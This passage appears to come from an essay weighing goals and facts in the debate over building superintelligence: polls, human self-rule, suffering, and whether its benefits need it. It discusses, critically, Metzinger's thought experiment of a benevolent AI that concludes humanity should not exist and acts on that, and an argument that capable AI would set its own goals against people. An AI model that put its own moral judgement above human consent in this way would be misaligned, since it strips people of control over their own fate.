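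These polls are good evidence that companies don't have public consent to go as fast as they can, but weaker evidence that the public has made an informed choice to wait. In the June survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. But respondents only had to agree or disagree, and didn't have to weigh control against getting cures sooner.

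### Human self-rule

Some people want humans to keep governing themselves even if an AI would govern them better. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which eight in ten American adults said the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control.

For someone who wants humans to keep governing themselves, a launch that kills nobody can still be a failure. Suppose half of all successful launches would leave a kind superintelligence making the important decisions. Human self-rule would then have a 40% chance of surviving if people launch now and a 45% chance if they wait ten years. If nobody ever launched, AI would not take it away. Waiting therefore helps much less than in the original example, and never launching becomes far more attractive. Enhancing people first also becomes more attractive, although a country run by a few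 hundred enhanced people would offer everyone else little self-rule.

Many people would presumably accept a superintelligence that only gave advice and that they could switch off. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophy paper from Stellenbosch University, gives a reason to doubt that this is possible. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, it argues that an AI able to solve problems that humans cannot would need the freedom to set its own goals, and might then choose goals that are bad for people. If so, waiting until we can control a superintelligence would in practice mean never building one. But AI has already proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, and it can do this on problems that people choose. So an AI can be better than people at some very hard tasks without choosing its own ultimate goals. It is unknown whether this would still be true of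 an AI that was better than people at nearly everything.

### Preventing suffering

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that wants only to do good and ends up wanting people not to exist. Quillette's *Plenty of Room for AI-nxiety* quotes the thought experiment at length. The AI's makers have succeeded completely, and it knows more about human psychology than all scientists together. It discovers that living creatures almost always suffer more than they are happy, and it knows that "no entity can suffer from its own non-existence". It therefore concludes that non-existence is best for all future conscious beings on Earth. People can't accept this conclusion because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a deep attachment to being alive, but the AI acts on it out of kindness.

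Quillette identifies three assumptions: that human morality is hopelessly inconsistent, that people have an existence bias, and that suffering outweighs happiness. The last is the hardest to prove. Metzinger points out that most people think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier, but this doesn't show how much more suffering should count. If a life contains 90 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, suffering must count more than three times as much as happiness for the life to be worse than nothing.

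The appeal to existence bias is flawed in a different way, because Metzinger's AI can use it to explain away people's statements that they are glad to be alive. No such statement could then count against the AI's conclusion. The AI also judges life by how creatures live now, though a superintelligence that could cure disease and depression could make their lives much better. It would be strange for such a capable mind to find no way of reducing suffering except to end all lives.

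The thought experiment is still useful because it involves no technical failure. The AI does what it believes is right, which isn't what people want. Anyone who worries about this has a reason to prefer an AI that asks for people's consent over one that does what it thinks best.

A person who cared only about preventing suffering would not count painless extinction as a loss, so the 20% risk in the original example would give them no reason to wait. Their choice would depend on whether superintelligence would relieve more suffering than it caused. They might consider settling the galaxy the worst outcome of all if many of the new minds suffered. Bostrom counts it as an enormous gain because he assumes that the lives would be worth living.

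### Whether the benefits need superintelligence

Most people who favour superintelligence want it for particular benefits, such as curing diseases or stopping climate change. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* questions whether it would provide them. The paper mainly criticises the proposal to keep building data centres even if they worsen climate change, in the hope that superintelligence will later solve the problem.

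One of its arguments is that intelligence isn't a single scale. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities suited to their ways of life, so more intelligence in general may not help with a particular problem. A superintelligence with every possible ability might need too much time and computing power to be useful soon, while a more limited one might lack the abilities the problem requires. This argument is less convincing now than when the paper was written, when it was easier to doubt that current methods would lead even to human-level AI. AI has since become much more capable across many fields.

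Its other, stronger argument is that climate change and poverty persist partly because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their own short-term interests. A more intelligent plan doesn't help if nobody follows it. Malaria still kills more than half a million people a year even though doctors know how to prevent and treat it. A superintelligence could sometimes make cooperation unnecessary, for example by inventing clean energy so cheap that every country would choose it for selfish reasons. The paper acknowledges this possibility but says nobody should count on it.

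The argument works less well for Alzheimer's disease, because nobody knows how to cure it, and government cooperation alone wouldn't produce a cure. Narrow AI might be enough for some diseases, and in those cases there would be little reason to risk building superintelligence. Suppose either narrow AI or superintelligence could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. With a 20% risk of extinction, superintelligence would give people an average of 48 years (0.8 × 60), compared with 60 from narrow AI.

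The case for superintelligence is weakest for climate change and hunger, and strongest for reversing ageing, where the most knowledge is missing and people could gain centuries of life. Most Americans have other benefits in mind. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, the main reasons they gave for developing advanced AI were to solve major social and scientific problems and to create abundance.

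### Goals and facts, case by case

A disagreement is about facts if both sides would choose the same course once they accepted the same numbers. The table shows the result of this test for each case.

| Case | Main goal | Facts that could change the answer | What might remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child with a dangerous tool | Avoiding irreversible harm | Whether lessons from weaker AI hold for stronger AI | Whether to live alongside a superior mind at all |
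| Better morals before greater intelligence | Preventing mass killing | How many people could cause a catastrophe, and whether any treatment works | Whether governments may change people's motives |
| Enhancing people first | Solving alignment | Whether today's researchers could solve it | Whether future safety justifies deaths during the wait |
| Jones's model | Greater well-being | The size of the risk, and how much longer people would live | How much risk to accept for extra wealth |
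| Bostrom's model | Longer lives for existing people | How fast safety improves | Whether future people count, and whether consent matters |
| Race to build first | Surviving without domination by a rival | Whether the rival would stop | How bad domination is compared with extinction |
| Past technologies | Safety, knowledge or victory | How dangerous the technology is | How much knowledge or power is worth the danger |
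| Bans on superintelligence | Survival and human control | Whether inspectors can enforce a ban | Whether any evidence of safety should end it |

Bostrom disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about facts. If he shared their view that disaster is almost certain and that safety research is slow, the best choice under his own model would be to wait for decades. But he and Häggström would still disagree even if they both accepted a 20% risk and the same rate of progress, because Häggström would object to a launch that most people hadn't agreed to.

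Harris shares Persson and Savulescu's goal of preventing great harm, and his disagreement with them is mostly about how easy such harm is to cause. Better evidence could bring them closer. It would be less likely to change Sparrow's view, because he objects to the power that moral enhancement would give governments, even if the treatment worked.

The attitude to risk assumed in Jones's model is a value judgement, though it looks like a technical detail. Economists can measure how much risk people take with their own money or health, but they cannot measure whose attitude to risk should decide for everyone.

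The same is true of the scores in the race between two countries. At a 30% risk of catastrophe, country A needed to be 47% confident that country B would stop, because domination by a rival was scored as only a fifth as bad as extinction. If A's leaders thought the two were equally bad, they would need to be 81% confident. Inspectors could tell them what B was doing, but A's leaders would still have to judge how bad domination by B would be.

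Supporters of a ban can also agree on the facts but want different things. The Statement on Superintelligence requires two things before a ban is lifted: scientific agreement about safety, which is largely a factual matter, and public support, which is a form of consent. If developers met both conditions, a signatory who wanted only safety and consent could support launching superintelligence, but one who wanted humans to remain the most capable minds on Earth would still oppose it.
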